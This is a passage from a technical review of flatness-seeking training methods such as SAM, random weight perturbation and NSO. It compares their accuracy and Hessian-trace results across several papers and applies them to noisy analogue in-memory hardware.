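Separate runs compared NSO with SAM on six datasets. Both methods used two backpropagations per step, and each was tuned over three perturbation sizes.

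| Dataset | SGD accuracy | SAM accuracy | NSO accuracy | SGD trace | SAM trace | NSO trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 4,128 | 2,429 | 1,728 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 13,188 | 9,227 | 5,244 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 5,471 | 4,499 | 3,678 |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 3,674 | 3,285 | 2,958 |
| Indoor scenes | 76.7 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 3,629 | 3,159 | 2,737 |
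| Retina | 62.2 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 28,607 | 15,444 | 10,970 |

NSO beat SAM on all six and also beat adaptive SAM. Its largest lead over SAM was on the retina images, where the difference amounts to five of the 250 test images. NSO also reduced the top eigenvalue by an average of 9.7% relative to the other methods, although its penalty targets the trace.

Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, is the exception to the link between flatness and accuracy. SGD had the highest trace there but was still 3 points more accurate than SAM and 1.9 points more accurate than NSO. In a separate test on indoor scenes, raising SAM's radius from 0.02 to 0.05 slightly lowered the trace but cut accuracy from 76.6% to 73.8%. A better estimate of the trace penalty therefore helps only where lowering the trace improves accuracy.

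Theory supports penalising the trace in matrix sensing, where the task is to recover a simple matrix from random measurements of its entries. Among the solutions that fit the measurements, a low trace corresponds to a low nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), and the true matrix has the lowest. Zhang and colleagues simulated a 100-by-100 case using full gradients, so that weight noise was the only source of randomness. Gradient descent overfitted, plain noise generalised, and paired noise reached an even lower validation loss. Plain noise can evidently work when the penalty suits the problem and minibatches add no noise.

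### Mixing in the ordinary loss

Li and colleagues dilute the noise instead of cancelling it. Their mixed RWP minimises $c\,L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma + (1-c)\,L$, where $c$ is normally one half. Each step uses two minibatches, one at noisy weights and one at the original weights:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\big[c\,\nabla L_{B_1}(w+\epsilon)+(1-c)\,\nabla L_{B_2}(w)\big].$$

Mixing multiplies the trace penalty by $c$ and the floor in the convergence bound by $c^2$. A larger noise scale can restore the penalty while keeping the randomness below that of plain RWP. The CIFAR experiments used $\sigma = 0.01$ for plain RWP and 0.015 for the mixed version. By the second-order formula, this gave the mixed version a 12.5% stronger penalty and a 25% smaller random term.

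To this order of approximation, mixing one draw at scale $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ half and half with the ordinary gradient gives the same penalty and the same random term as averaging two independent draws at scale $\sigma$. NSO removes the random term entirely for the same number of gradients, so NSO should work better in theory, but neither paper's main experiments include the other's method. Any advantage of mixing over averaging two draws must come from effects beyond the second-order formula. Li and colleagues suggest that the noisy loss finds a broad flat region and the ordinary loss restores local detail.

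A second change adapts the noise to past gradients. With the settings they recommend, each weight in filter $j$ gets noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\|w^{(j)}\|_2^2}{\sqrt{1+0.1\sum_{i<t}0.99^{\,t-1-i}\,\|g_i^{(j)}\|_2^2}},$$

where $g_i^{(j)}$ is the filter's gradient at step $i$. If that gradient has had a steady norm of 1, the standard deviation falls by 45%. With a norm of 0.1 it falls by about 2%. Filters with large gradients often lie in sharply curved directions, where noise does the most damage. The adjustment therefore makes training steadier, but it also weakens the penalty on those filters, so the method no longer minimises the same averaged objective.

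The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much each change contributed. The times assume that independent gradients run in parallel.

| Method | Computation | Training time | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1× | 1× | 76.62 |
| RWP | 1× | 1× | 76.77 |
| Adaptive RWP | 1× | 1× | 77.02 |
| SAM | 2× | 2× | 77.15 |
| Mixed RWP | 2× | 1× | 77.82 |
| Mixed adaptive RWP | 2× | 1× | 78.04 |

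The same order holds for the other three networks trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. Mixing contributes most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, plain RWP already beat SGD on a ResNet-18, 80.21% to 78.10%, and the mixed adaptive version reached 81.38%. On a larger WideResNet, SAM still did slightly better than the mixed adaptive version, 84.68% to 84.62%.

The ImageNet evidence for adaptive noise is less reliable than the table suggests. An earlier paper by Li and colleagues, *Efficient Generalization Improvement Guided by Random Weight Perturbation*, reports 78.04% for mixed RWP without adaptive noise. That figure and its results for two other networks match, to two decimals, those the later paper gives for the adaptive version. The later paper lists lower figures for mixed RWP alone, so the two papers differ on how much adaptive noise adds.

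The earlier paper also tried mixing the ordinary gradient into SAM's update. This raised accuracy by only about 0.12 points, which fits the idea that mixing mainly repairs a problem specific to large random noise. Mixed RWP had a wider lead on corrupted images. At the most severe corruption level, it beat SAM in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

### Equal computation and equal time

In the ImageNet table's comparison with SGD, mixed RWP does twice as much computation and processes twice as many images in the same number of steps, because it uses two minibatches per step. SAM also does twice as much computation as SGD, but it uses the same images for both gradients.

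In a fairer test on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues (2022) trained SGD for 200 epochs and the other two methods for 100, which equalised total computation.

| Network | SGD | SAM | Mixed RWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.43 | 75.24 | 76.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.10 | 79.42 | 79.95 |
| WideResNet-16-8 | 81.39 | 82.49 | 82.64 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 82.51 | 83.28 | 83.58 |

Mixed RWP beat both methods on every network, though its lead over SAM on the two WideResNets was at most 0.3 points. It processed as many images as SGD and twice as many as SAM. The extra images probably explain little of its advantage, since the difference between using one batch and two was only 0.24 points in the test described earlier.

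The claim that mixed RWP halves SAM's training time depends on extra hardware. On CIFAR with a ResNet-18, a step took 0.100 seconds with SGD and 0.195 with SAM, each on one GPU, and 0.105 with mixed RWP on two. A mixed RWP step therefore used 0.210 seconds of GPU time, slightly more than a SAM step. SAM could also use a second GPU by splitting each minibatch between the two. Mixed RWP is simpler to run on extra GPUs because its two gradients can be computed in parallel, and NSO has the same advantage.

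### How many steps each kind of perturbation needs

The useful term is small even when the estimate has no noise, because a random perturbation of a given length has only a small component along the sharp directions. *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) analyses how many steps it takes to find a flat minimum with random perturbations and with perturbations along gradients.

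They measure flatness by the trace divided by the number of weights. A point is an approximately flat minimum if it lies within $\tau$ of a minimum and this measure changes at a rate of at most $\sqrt\tau$ along the set of minima. Their first algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is small. It then adds the gradient from a point at distance $\rho$ in a random direction, after removing the component along the ordinary gradient so that the addition does not work against descent.

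The second algorithm replaces the random direction with the gradient of one randomly chosen example, with a random sign, and evaluates that example's gradient at the perturbed point. Ahn and colleagues prove the following limits on the number of steps, ignoring constant factors:

$$\text{random: } \tau^{-3}, \qquad\qquad \text{example gradients: } \frac{1}{d\,\tau^{2}}\,\max\!\left(1,\frac{1}{d^3\tau}\right).$$

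With ten weights and $\tau = 0.01$, these expressions equal a million and a thousand. With a million weights, the second falls below 1, so it can't be a literal count. The expression omits constants and a final phase of ordinary gradient descent, which takes about $\tau^{-1}\ln(1/\tau)$ steps.

The advantage has the same cause as single-example SAM's effect on the trace. Near a perfect fit, the curvature along one example's gradient equals the whole trace of that example's Hessian, whereas the curvature along a random direction is on average $1/d$ of the trace. For steps of the same length, the useful term is therefore $d$ times as large along the gradient. If the algorithm used the example's gradient to choose the direction but evaluated the full loss there, this factor would fall to roughly $d/n$ when the examples' gradients are perpendicular.

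The factor of $d$ assumes perturbations of equal length. Random noise that is $\sqrt d$ times longer gives an equally large useful term, but it also makes $H\epsilon$ large again and moves the weights to where the expansion may fail. The theorems give only upper bounds and analyse modified algorithms that start close to a minimum, so they do not prove that plain RWP must be slower than SAM. Because the example gradients have random signs and lower the trace, the result is best read as a comparison of two ways to reach the minima that the averaged objective prefers.

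Ahn and colleagues tested both algorithms on a ResNet-18 that started from a deliberately bad solution, with 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but 48% on the test images. They chose a learning rate so small that SGD could not leave this solution. With batches of 128, gradient-based perturbations raised test accuracy faster than random ones, even at a smaller radius. Reducing the batch size to one also helped, as the theory predicts. Training accuracy stayed at 100% while the trace of the Hessian fell steadily.

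## Controlled tests of random against gradient directions

SAM and RWP differ in the direction and length of their perturbations, and often in the number of gradients per step, so a difference in accuracy rarely has one obvious cause. A few experiments change only the perturbation. In these, random noise does not help at SAM's radius. At a radius thousands of times larger, it can match SAM's accuracy, though the model usually fits the training data less well.

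### A random direction at SAM's radius

Han, Kleesiek and Kamp, in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs without data augmentation, using batches of 64 and a constant learning rate of 0.01. In one control they replaced SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length, 0.09, and kept the rest of the procedure. The table gives accuracy over the last 50 epochs, averaged over three seeds. All three methods used a weight decay of 0.0002.

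| Method | Training accuracy, % | Validation accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| SAM with a random direction | 99.0 | 76.5 |
| SGD | 99.0 | 76.7 |

Replacing the gradient direction with a random one removed all of SAM's advantage. The table overstates that advantage because this weight decay works poorly for SGD. SGD reached 78.1% with no weight decay and 78.4% with a quarter of the amount used here, so SAM's lead over the best SGD run is about 2 points.

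The square-root-of-$d$ argument predicts the random direction's failure. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a random vector of length 0.09 changes a typical weight by about 0.00003 and should barely raise the loss. The result shows that SAM needs the gradient direction at this radius, but it does not show that averaging fails when the noise raises the loss as much as SAM's step does.

### Longer noise

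Han and colleagues also trained with plain RWP, adding Gaussian noise of the same scale to every weight. Without weight decay, a scale of 0.075 worked best of the three they tested on all seeds. Noise of that scale has a length of about 250, or 2,800 times SAM's radius.

| Noise scale | Training, no decay | Validation, no decay | Training, decay 0.0002 | Validation, decay 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
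| 0 (SGD) | 100.0 | 78.1 | 99.0 | 76.7 |
| 0.0625 | 98.5 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| 0.075 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| 0.0875 | 89.8 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 79.9 |

At SAM's weight decay, noise of scale 0.0625 therefore beat SAM by 1.1 points. This comparison somewhat favours the noise, because Han and colleagues chose the three scales from 60 settings by validation accuracy on one seed but report SAM at a single radius. They also did not measure how much each perturbation raised the loss, so even this test does not match the two methods as the theory would require.

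The two methods reached similar validation accuracy, but SAM fitted the training images perfectly, while the network trained with noise of scale 0.0625 and weight decay misclassified almost 12% of them. The gap between training and validation accuracy was only 6.7 points for the noise-trained network, against 19.5 for SAM. The constant learning rate may explain part of the poor fit, since the jitter that noise causes shrinks only when the learning rate falls.

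The effect of weight decay on the fit has a plausible explanation too. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs, which makes a convolutional layer's function independent of the overall size of its weights. Larger weights therefore reduce the effect of noise of a fixed scale, and weight decay limits their growth.

### Replaying SAM's perturbations

To find out which features of SAM's perturbations matter, Han and colleagues devised a test they call statistical replay:

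1. Train a network with SAM and record the perturbation at every step.
2. For each window of ten minibatches, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the perturbation to each weight.
3. Train a new network with SGD, but take each gradient at weights perturbed by a fresh random draw based on these statistics.

The new perturbation is

$$\xi = b\,\mu + a\big[(1-\lambda)\,s\odot z + \lambda\,\sigma_0\,\eta\big],$$

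where $z$ and $\eta$ are standard Gaussian vectors and $\odot$ multiplies them weight by weight. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the sizes of the random part and the mean. Pure replay sets $\lambda = 0$ and uses only the recorded statistics. Mixed replay sets $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.4$, which adds noise of equal scale to every weight.

Pure replay reached 78.4% to 78.6% without weight decay, barely above SGD's 78.1%, so the typical size and average direction of SAM's perturbation to each weight do not account for its benefit. Replay discards both the correlations between weights and the link between a perturbation and the minibatch that produced it. This test can't separate the effects of discarding each, but the earlier experiments with different batches for the two gradients suggest that the link to the minibatch matters a great deal.

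Mixed replay did better, reaching up to 80.1%. Most of that gain probably comes from the added noise and not from SAM's statistics. The squares of the recorded means and standard deviations sum to the square of SAM's radius, so the replayed part has a length of at most about 0.15. The added noise is more than 1,000 times as long. Sorting the runs without weight decay by the scale of this noise puts mixed replay and plain noise on nearly the same curve:

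| Noise scale | Method | Training accuracy, % | Validation accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Mixed replay | 99.4 | 79.8 |
| 0.06 | Mixed replay | 98.7 | 79.8 |
| 0.0625 | Plain noise | 98.5 | 79.5 |
| 0.07 | Mixed replay | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| 0.075 | Plain noise | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| 0.0875 | Plain noise | 89.8 | 79.6 |

One result suggests the recorded part still has some effect. When Han and colleagues shuffled the recorded windows within each epoch, or shuffled whole epochs, the accuracy of mixed replay fell in all six comparisons, by 0.15 to 0.84 points. But these comparisons share three unshuffled baselines, each an average of only three runs, so a few baseline runs that scored high by chance could produce this pattern.

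Which layers are perturbed seems to matter more. Restricting mixed replay to the network's four main groups of layers, at a noise scale of 0.06 and without weight decay, gave 80.7% validation accuracy and 99.0% training accuracy, both close to SAM's. Perturbing only the final classification layer gave about 76%, worse than SGD. Han and colleagues did not test plain noise on the same four groups, so it is unclear whether SAM's statistics contributed to that result.

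Han and colleagues also tested direct penalties on the trace and on the top eigenvalue. The better one reached 78.6%, well below SAM. Both penalties covered only the final layer's curvature, and they did not tune the coefficients extensively, so the result is only weak evidence about penalising the trace of the full Hessian.

*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* turns SAM's perturbation towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction of steepest curvature, and reports practical gains.

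### Earlier comparisons

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) compared full-data and minibatch SAM and also tested random perturbations, which gave only a marginal improvement. They used data augmentation and a falling learning rate. Their plotted radii run from 0.01 to 100, whereas the equal-radius control of Han and colleagues used only SAM's radius. A perturbation of length 100 amounts to about 0.03 per weight in a ResNet-18.

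The full-data SAM, which also gave little improvement, was an approximation that computed the uphill step on a second minibatch instead of the whole training set. Its failure therefore repeats the finding that SAM needs the same batch for both gradients, and it does not test the exact maximum of the full training loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point out that the PAC-Bayes bound is loosest for SAM on minibatches, the only one of the three methods that helped substantially, so the bound ranks the methods wrongly.

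An older comparison used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) also perturbed the weights to raise the loss on these images. They limited the perturbation's length in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of that layer's weights, and compared it with random perturbations of many sizes, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

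At $\gamma = 0.005$, the uphill perturbation raised the best accuracy on attacked test images from 52.79% to 55.39%. Random perturbations barely changed this accuracy up to $\gamma = 0.3$ and lowered it from about $\gamma = 0.6$ upward. They had to reach $\gamma = 1$, where the noise is as large as the weights, to make the loss about as flat as the uphill perturbation had. At that size, accuracy on attacked training images fell severely, and test accuracy also fell.

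This test is more informative than one at equal radius because it compares the methods at similar flatness. Wu and colleagues measured flatness along random directions, which is close to what the averaged objective penalises. The uphill method achieved the same flatness with a much better fit, so it probably also reached a lower averaged loss than the random method. If so, the experiment shows a failure of training with one large random draw per step, not of the averaged objective.

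The size of the benefit may be specific to adversarial training, where accuracy on attacked test images often peaks early and then declines. On CIFAR-100, the uphill perturbation raised peak accuracy from 27.2% to 30.7% (3.5 points) and final accuracy from 20.8% to 30.3% (9.5 points). *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the method's gain mainly to suppressing this late decline. It also finds that large weight perturbations lower even the peak accuracy.

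### Two parts of the Hessian

Poor results from random noise need not come from the estimate of the gradient. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in sharpness regularization*, argue that weight noise penalises the wrong quantity. Let $z$ be the vector of a network's outputs before they become probabilities, and let $J$ contain the first derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. The chain rule splits the Hessian into the same two parts as in the analysis of single-example SAM, now for several outputs:

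$$H = \underbrace{J^\top (\nabla_z^2 L)\, J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,\nabla_w^2 z_k}_{\text{nonlinear modelling error}}.$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix gives the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. For common losses such as cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues. The nonlinear modelling error (NME) contains the curvature of the outputs, multiplied by how strongly the loss responds to each output, and can have eigenvalues of either sign. Singh and colleagues call the NME the functional Hessian and use the same split to divide SAM's effect on sharpness into two parts.

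Many analyses, including Chris Bishop's 1995 treatment of training with noise, drop the NME because it is zero at a perfect fit. But training follows the gradient of a penalty, which can be non-zero even where the penalty itself is zero.

The effect appears in a network with one weight $w$, output $w^2$ and target 1. Its loss is $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2$, half the double well used earlier. The Gauss–Newton part of the curvature is $4w^2$ and the NME is $2(w^2-1)$. At the perfect fit $w = 1$, the Gauss–Newton part is 4 with slope 8, and the NME is zero with slope 4. Weight noise pushes $w$ away from the fit with a force proportional to the sum of these slopes, so the NME contributes a third of it.

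With noise of scale 0.3, the averaged loss is lowest at $w \approx 0.85$, where the training loss is 0.036. Penalising only the Gauss–Newton part with the same strength moves the minimum to $w \approx 0.91$, where the training loss is 0.016. Including the NME more than doubles the training loss at the minimum in this example.

A gradient penalty, by contrast, has the value $\rho\|\nabla L\|$, which contains no second derivatives and is zero at every perfect fit, so it does not push the weights away from one. It contributes $\rho Hu$ to the update, where $u$ is the unit vector along the gradient. Both parts of the Hessian therefore influence the direction of training, but the penalty does not reward a small or negative NME trace. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that using the NME in the update helps, while penalizing it does harm.

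### Changing the second derivative

Dauphin and colleagues tested the first half of this claim with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, averaging results over five seeds. They compared ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function equal to $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Without a gradient penalty, both activations reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty increased towards $\rho = 0.1$, accuracy rose with GELU and fell with ReLU.

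This is because much of the NME depends on the activation's second derivative. ReLU's second derivative is zero except at the point where the unit switches on, and software sets it to zero there too. The penalty's update therefore lacks information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off. GELU changes gradually, so its second derivative carries some of that information.

The researchers then changed the activation function's second derivative without changing the network's outputs or first derivatives. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative, a smooth bump around zero, made it almost as accurate as GELU when trained with the penalty. Setting GELU's second derivative to zero made it perform as poorly as unmodified ReLU. These results are strong evidence that the NME matters for gradient penalties.

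These results are less informative about SAM and RWP, which both use ordinary gradients at perturbed weights. A finite step can move a unit across its switching point, so the gradient at the end of the step includes the effect of the switch. SAM worked with both activations in a comparison over two seeds.

### The wrong penalty or a noisy estimate?

The second half of the claim rests on three ways of penalising curvature during training. The first was plain weight noise, the second explicitly added an estimate of the Hessian's trace, $\epsilon^\top H\epsilon$, to the loss, and the third penalised only the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix. The Gauss–Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two methods gave little improvement.

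The explicit trace penalty helps separate the two explanations because it never includes $H\epsilon$, the main source of randomness in an RWP step. It still did not do much better than plain noise. Dauphin and colleagues also tried two random vectors per step instead of one and saw no change. These results count against estimator noise as the whole explanation, although a second vector reduces the remaining randomness by only 29%.

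However, the Gauss–Newton penalty differs from the other two in its estimator as well as its target. It samples a label for each image from the network's predicted probabilities and penalises the squared length of the gradient computed with that label. Its randomness comes from choosing among classes rather than from a Gaussian vector with millions of components, so some of the 1.6% may come from a steadier estimate.

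In a fully connected ReLU network without normalisation, each output is linear in any single weight except at the switching points. The diagonal of the NME is therefore zero, and the full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix have the same trace. Any difference between the two explicit penalties in such a network would have to come from how they are estimated. Standard ResNets use batch normalisation, which breaks this equality, so this argument does not establish what happened on ImageNet.

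The earlier fine-tuning results for NSO, which cancels $H\epsilon$, suggest the opposite. NSO was more accurate than plain RWP although both penalise the NME, so a fault in that penalty cannot explain the difference. The fine-tuning and ImageNet results may differ because the NME matters less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, since a pretrained network may need only small changes to its features.

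A cleaner test would be to train from scratch and estimate both traces with the same Gaussian vectors, using $\epsilon^\top H\epsilon$ for the Hessian and $\epsilon^\top J^\top(\nabla_z^2L)J\epsilon$ for the Gauss–Newton matrix. If the Gauss–Newton penalty still outperformed the Hessian penalty, the NME would be the better explanation. Adding NSO to the comparison would show how much of plain RWP's weakness comes from $H\epsilon$ alone.

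## When the deployed weights are themselves noisy

So far the noise has been present only during training, and the trained network has run with exact weights. Some chips cannot store weights exactly, so the deployed weights always contain random errors. On such chips, lowering the averaged loss is the goal itself, not just a means to better accuracy.

### Why chips perturb weights

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents flowing into the same wire add up. So the chip can multiply inputs by weights and sum the results without moving the weights out of memory, which saves energy. But the weights are only as precise as the devices. In *SAMSON*, Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) list three sources of error: writing sets a conductance slightly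 off its target, every reading adds noise, and conductances drift over time.

The chip assigns its highest conductance to the largest weight in a layer and scales the others in proportion. Mordido and colleagues use measurements from a million phase-change memory devices, in which the typical error is 0.94 on a conductance scale that ends at 25. The typical error in a weight is therefore about 3.8% of the largest weight in its layer. Shrinking all the weights doesn't reduce this percentage, because the errors shrink by the same factor.

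The expected loss of the deployed network is

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\epsilon)\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ now comes from the chip. This is the quantity that a PAC-Bayes bound limits, so the extra assumption needed to reach the noise-free network is no longer necessary. But training can lower this average only on the training data. Writing errors also stay in place once the chip is programmed, so each chip is a single draw, and a manufacturer may care about the worst chips as well as the average one.

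*Network Insensitivity to Parameter Noise via Parameter Attack During Training* describes calibrating every device, or training a separate network for each chip, as too expensive for commercial use. A common alternative, noise-aware training, adds simulated chip noise during training and is essentially RWP. Newer methods are still compared with it, including the one Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose for transformers in *ABNAT*.

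### SAM at low noise, RWP at high noise

Philip Jacobson and colleagues compare the two methods in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and then added Gaussian noise to its weights. The noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ is given as a fraction of the largest weight in each filter, as their description requires, although their formula makes the variance proportional to that weight. Each figure below is an average over three trained networks and, where there is noise, ten noise draws. For SAM and RWP, the table gives the result for the best constant perturbation strength at each level of test noise.

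| Test noise | SGD | SAM | RWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 61.4 |

SAM does better than RWP at a noise level of 0.02, and RWP does better at 0.05 and 0.07. At 0.03, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between SAM training runs. The pattern held on all seven residual networks tested, with SAM ahead by 1.4 to 2.3 points at 0.02 and RWP ahead by 5.1 to 11.5 points at 0.07.

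At low noise, SAM leads mostly because it is more accurate without noise. Noise of 0.02 lowers the accuracy of each method's best network by about one point. At 0.07, the best SAM network loses about 28 points and the best RWP network loses about 16.

Jacobson and colleagues probably understate RWP's lead at high noise, because for each run they kept the epoch with the highest accuracy on noisy test images. This helps SGD and SAM considerably, since that accuracy peaks and then declines as they continue training, but it does little for strong RWP, whose accuracy rises until training converges.

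RWP also does not require knowing the shape of the noise. When the test noise followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, RWP trained with Gaussian noise came within 0.4 points of RWP trained with Laplace noise at every noise level tested.

### Training noise larger than test noise

Jacobson and colleagues found that training with more noise than the chip produces was better than matching the chip's noise. At a test noise scale of 0.05, the best training noise was 0.06, which gave 71.0% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for matching noise. At 0.07, the best was 0.08, the largest they tried, and the gain over matching noise was 2.0 points. At 0.02, the gain was only 0.01 points, and without test noise, training without noise was best.

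Their explanation is a bound for training noise larger than test noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{test}}}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\epsilon)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\big[L(w+\epsilon)\big] + h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function. The proof has two steps. A PAC-Bayes bound first limits the loss on new data under the training noise. If the Hessian of that loss has a positive trace, less noise means a lower loss, so the same bound also holds for the smaller test noise. Raising $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ raises the first term on the right and lowers the second, and the sum may be smallest above $\sigma_{\text{test}}$.

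The bound is consistent with this result but gives little reason to expect it. For 11 million weights with a norm of 80 and 50,000 training images, $h$ is about 2.2 at a noise scale of 0.08 and 0.36 at 0.5. With a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is therefore lower for a network that fails on every training image at scale 0.5 than for one that fits them all perfectly at 0.08. The bound also applies when the test noise is zero, where adding training noise lowered accuracy.

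The trace formula suggests a simpler explanation. Training penalises the curvature of the training loss, but the harm from noise after deployment depends on the curvature of the loss on new data. Jacobson and colleagues found that noise almost always raises the test loss more than the training loss. If the trace on new data were always 1.5 times the trace on the training data, training noise 1.22 times as large as the deployment noise would give the right penalty. In practice the ratio is not constant, because late in training the sharpness on test data often rose while the sharpness on training data fell.

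Results on TinyImageNet confirm that the benefit comes from better generalisation, not from a closer fit to the training data. Under noise of 0.05, a network trained with noise of 0.04 classified 82.0% of training images and 48.8% of test images correctly. A network trained with noise of 0.08 classified 68.5% of training images and 54.3% of test images correctly. The network with the lower averaged training loss can therefore be the worse one to deploy, even when the goal is a low averaged loss on new data.

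SAM shows the same separation at low noise. With a radius of 0.4 and test noise of 0.02, it reached a test accuracy of 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for the best constant-strength RWP network. However, its noisy training accuracy was lower than that of every constant-strength RWP network except the one trained at 0.08. Its advantage therefore does not come from minimising the averaged training loss better.

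### Why SAM fails at a large radius

On CIFAR-100, the best SAM radius stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 at every level of test noise, although more noise would seem to call for a larger radius. With a radius of 0.8, accuracy fell to 72.3% without noise and 19.0% at a noise level of 0.07, far below SGD.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to what they call a flatness-induced vanishing gradient. SAM's uphill step reaches much sharper points than random noise does, so its updates quickly drive the weights towards flat regions. Gradients there are small, and training stalls before reaching a low loss. In their measurements, SAM's gradients at the perturbed weights were much smaller than RWP's, and its weights moved a much shorter total distance.

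This can happen, for example, when a loss with one weight $x$ is constant for $x<0$ and falls with slope $-s$ for $x>0$. If $x$ is between 0 and $\rho$, SAM's uphill step lands on the flat part, where the gradient is zero, so the weight does not move. Averaging over Gaussian noise instead gives a gradient of $-s\,\Phi(x/\sigma)$, whose magnitude is at least $s/2$ whenever $x>0$.

This fits the earlier analysis of the worst-case objective, which early in training mainly penalises gradient length. A large radius makes that penalty strong enough to keep the weights on a plateau. But the measurements show only that short gradients and poor training occur together. Raising SAM's learning rate to compensate for the shorter gradients would test whether they are the cause.

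### Raising the perturbation during training

If large perturbations do most harm early on, they should start small. Jacobson and colleagues tried two schedules, and the one that usually worked better was

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{t}{T^*},\,1\right),$$

with the SAM radius raised in the same way. They call it quadratic because the variance grows with the square of time, although the noise scale itself rises in a straight line.

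At test noise of 0.07, this schedule raised RWP's accuracy from 61.4% to 65.3% and SAM's from 53.6% to 60.2%. At 0.02, RWP gained 0.6 points and SAM gained 0.4. The best final SAM radius rose to 1.0, which would have ruined training if applied from the start. SAM worked best when the radius reached its maximum about a quarter of the way through training, while RWP worked best when the noise reached its maximum more than halfway through.

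The schedule improved SAM's fit to the training data as well as its test accuracy. On TinyImageNet, with a final radius of 0.4, accuracy on training images under noise of 0.05 rose from 12.8% to 51.6%, although the constant-radius runs varied widely. Zhang and colleagues found no significant gain from rising noise, but this does not contradict the result, because they fine-tuned pretrained networks, which have already passed the early phase where the problem is worst.

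### Simulated memory devices

On real devices, errors depend on the stored value in more complicated ways. Jacobson and colleagues therefore simulated resistive memory (RRAM) and SONOS, a type of flash memory. The errors in the RRAM weights were about ten times as large as those in the SONOS weights.

| Method | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 65.6 | 79.3 |
| SAM, best constant radius | 68.4 | 80.3 |
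| SAM, rising radius | 66.2 | 80.8 |
| RWP, best constant noise | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| RWP, rising noise | 74.3 | 78.9 |

RWP has the highest accuracy on RRAM and SAM has the highest on SONOS, as expected from the Gaussian tests. SGD loses no accuracy on SONOS, so the SONOS results mostly measure ordinary generalisation, and RWP does not beat SGD there. The rising schedule gives mixed results. It lowers SAM's accuracy on RRAM, though by less than the variation between training runs.

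Mordido and colleagues reached a different conclusion about high noise. They multiplied each weight by a random factor with mean 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4. At 0.4, the typical error is 10% of the largest weight if the root-mean-square weight is a quarter of the largest. Sharpness-aware training combined with weight clipping, which forces all weights into a narrow range, gave a better balance between accuracy with and without noise than training with additive noise. The best variant was their own, SAMSON, which divides each weight by the norm of its layer before scaling the perturbation.

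This comparison was less favorable to random-noise training than Jacobson and colleagues' was. Mordido and colleagues tuned SAM's radius but fixed the training noise at the measured 3.8% of each layer's largest weight. They also trained with equally large noise for every weight in a layer but tested with noise proportional to each weight. In a simulation of phase-change memory one year after programming, all the sharpness-aware methods kept more accuracy than SGD.

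Researchers have not settled how closely the training noise should imitate the chip. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that noise-aware training usually relies on idealised noise. They use a detailed noise simulation to compute the network's output but ignore it when computing gradients. This raised image-classification accuracy by up to 5.3% over standard noise-aware training. *ASSERT* (2026) fits its noise model to several physical chips and includes errors in each layer's output, which weight noise alone does not cover.

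### Why two papers disagree about clean accuracy

Without test noise, RWP scored slightly lower (79.0%) than SGD (79.3%) in Jacobson and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues found it 2.1 points above SGD with the same architecture and dataset. The papers' training settings differ in several ways, but SAM's lead over SGD was similar in both, at 1.8 and 2.4 points, so whatever caused the discrepancy must affect RWP much more than SAM.

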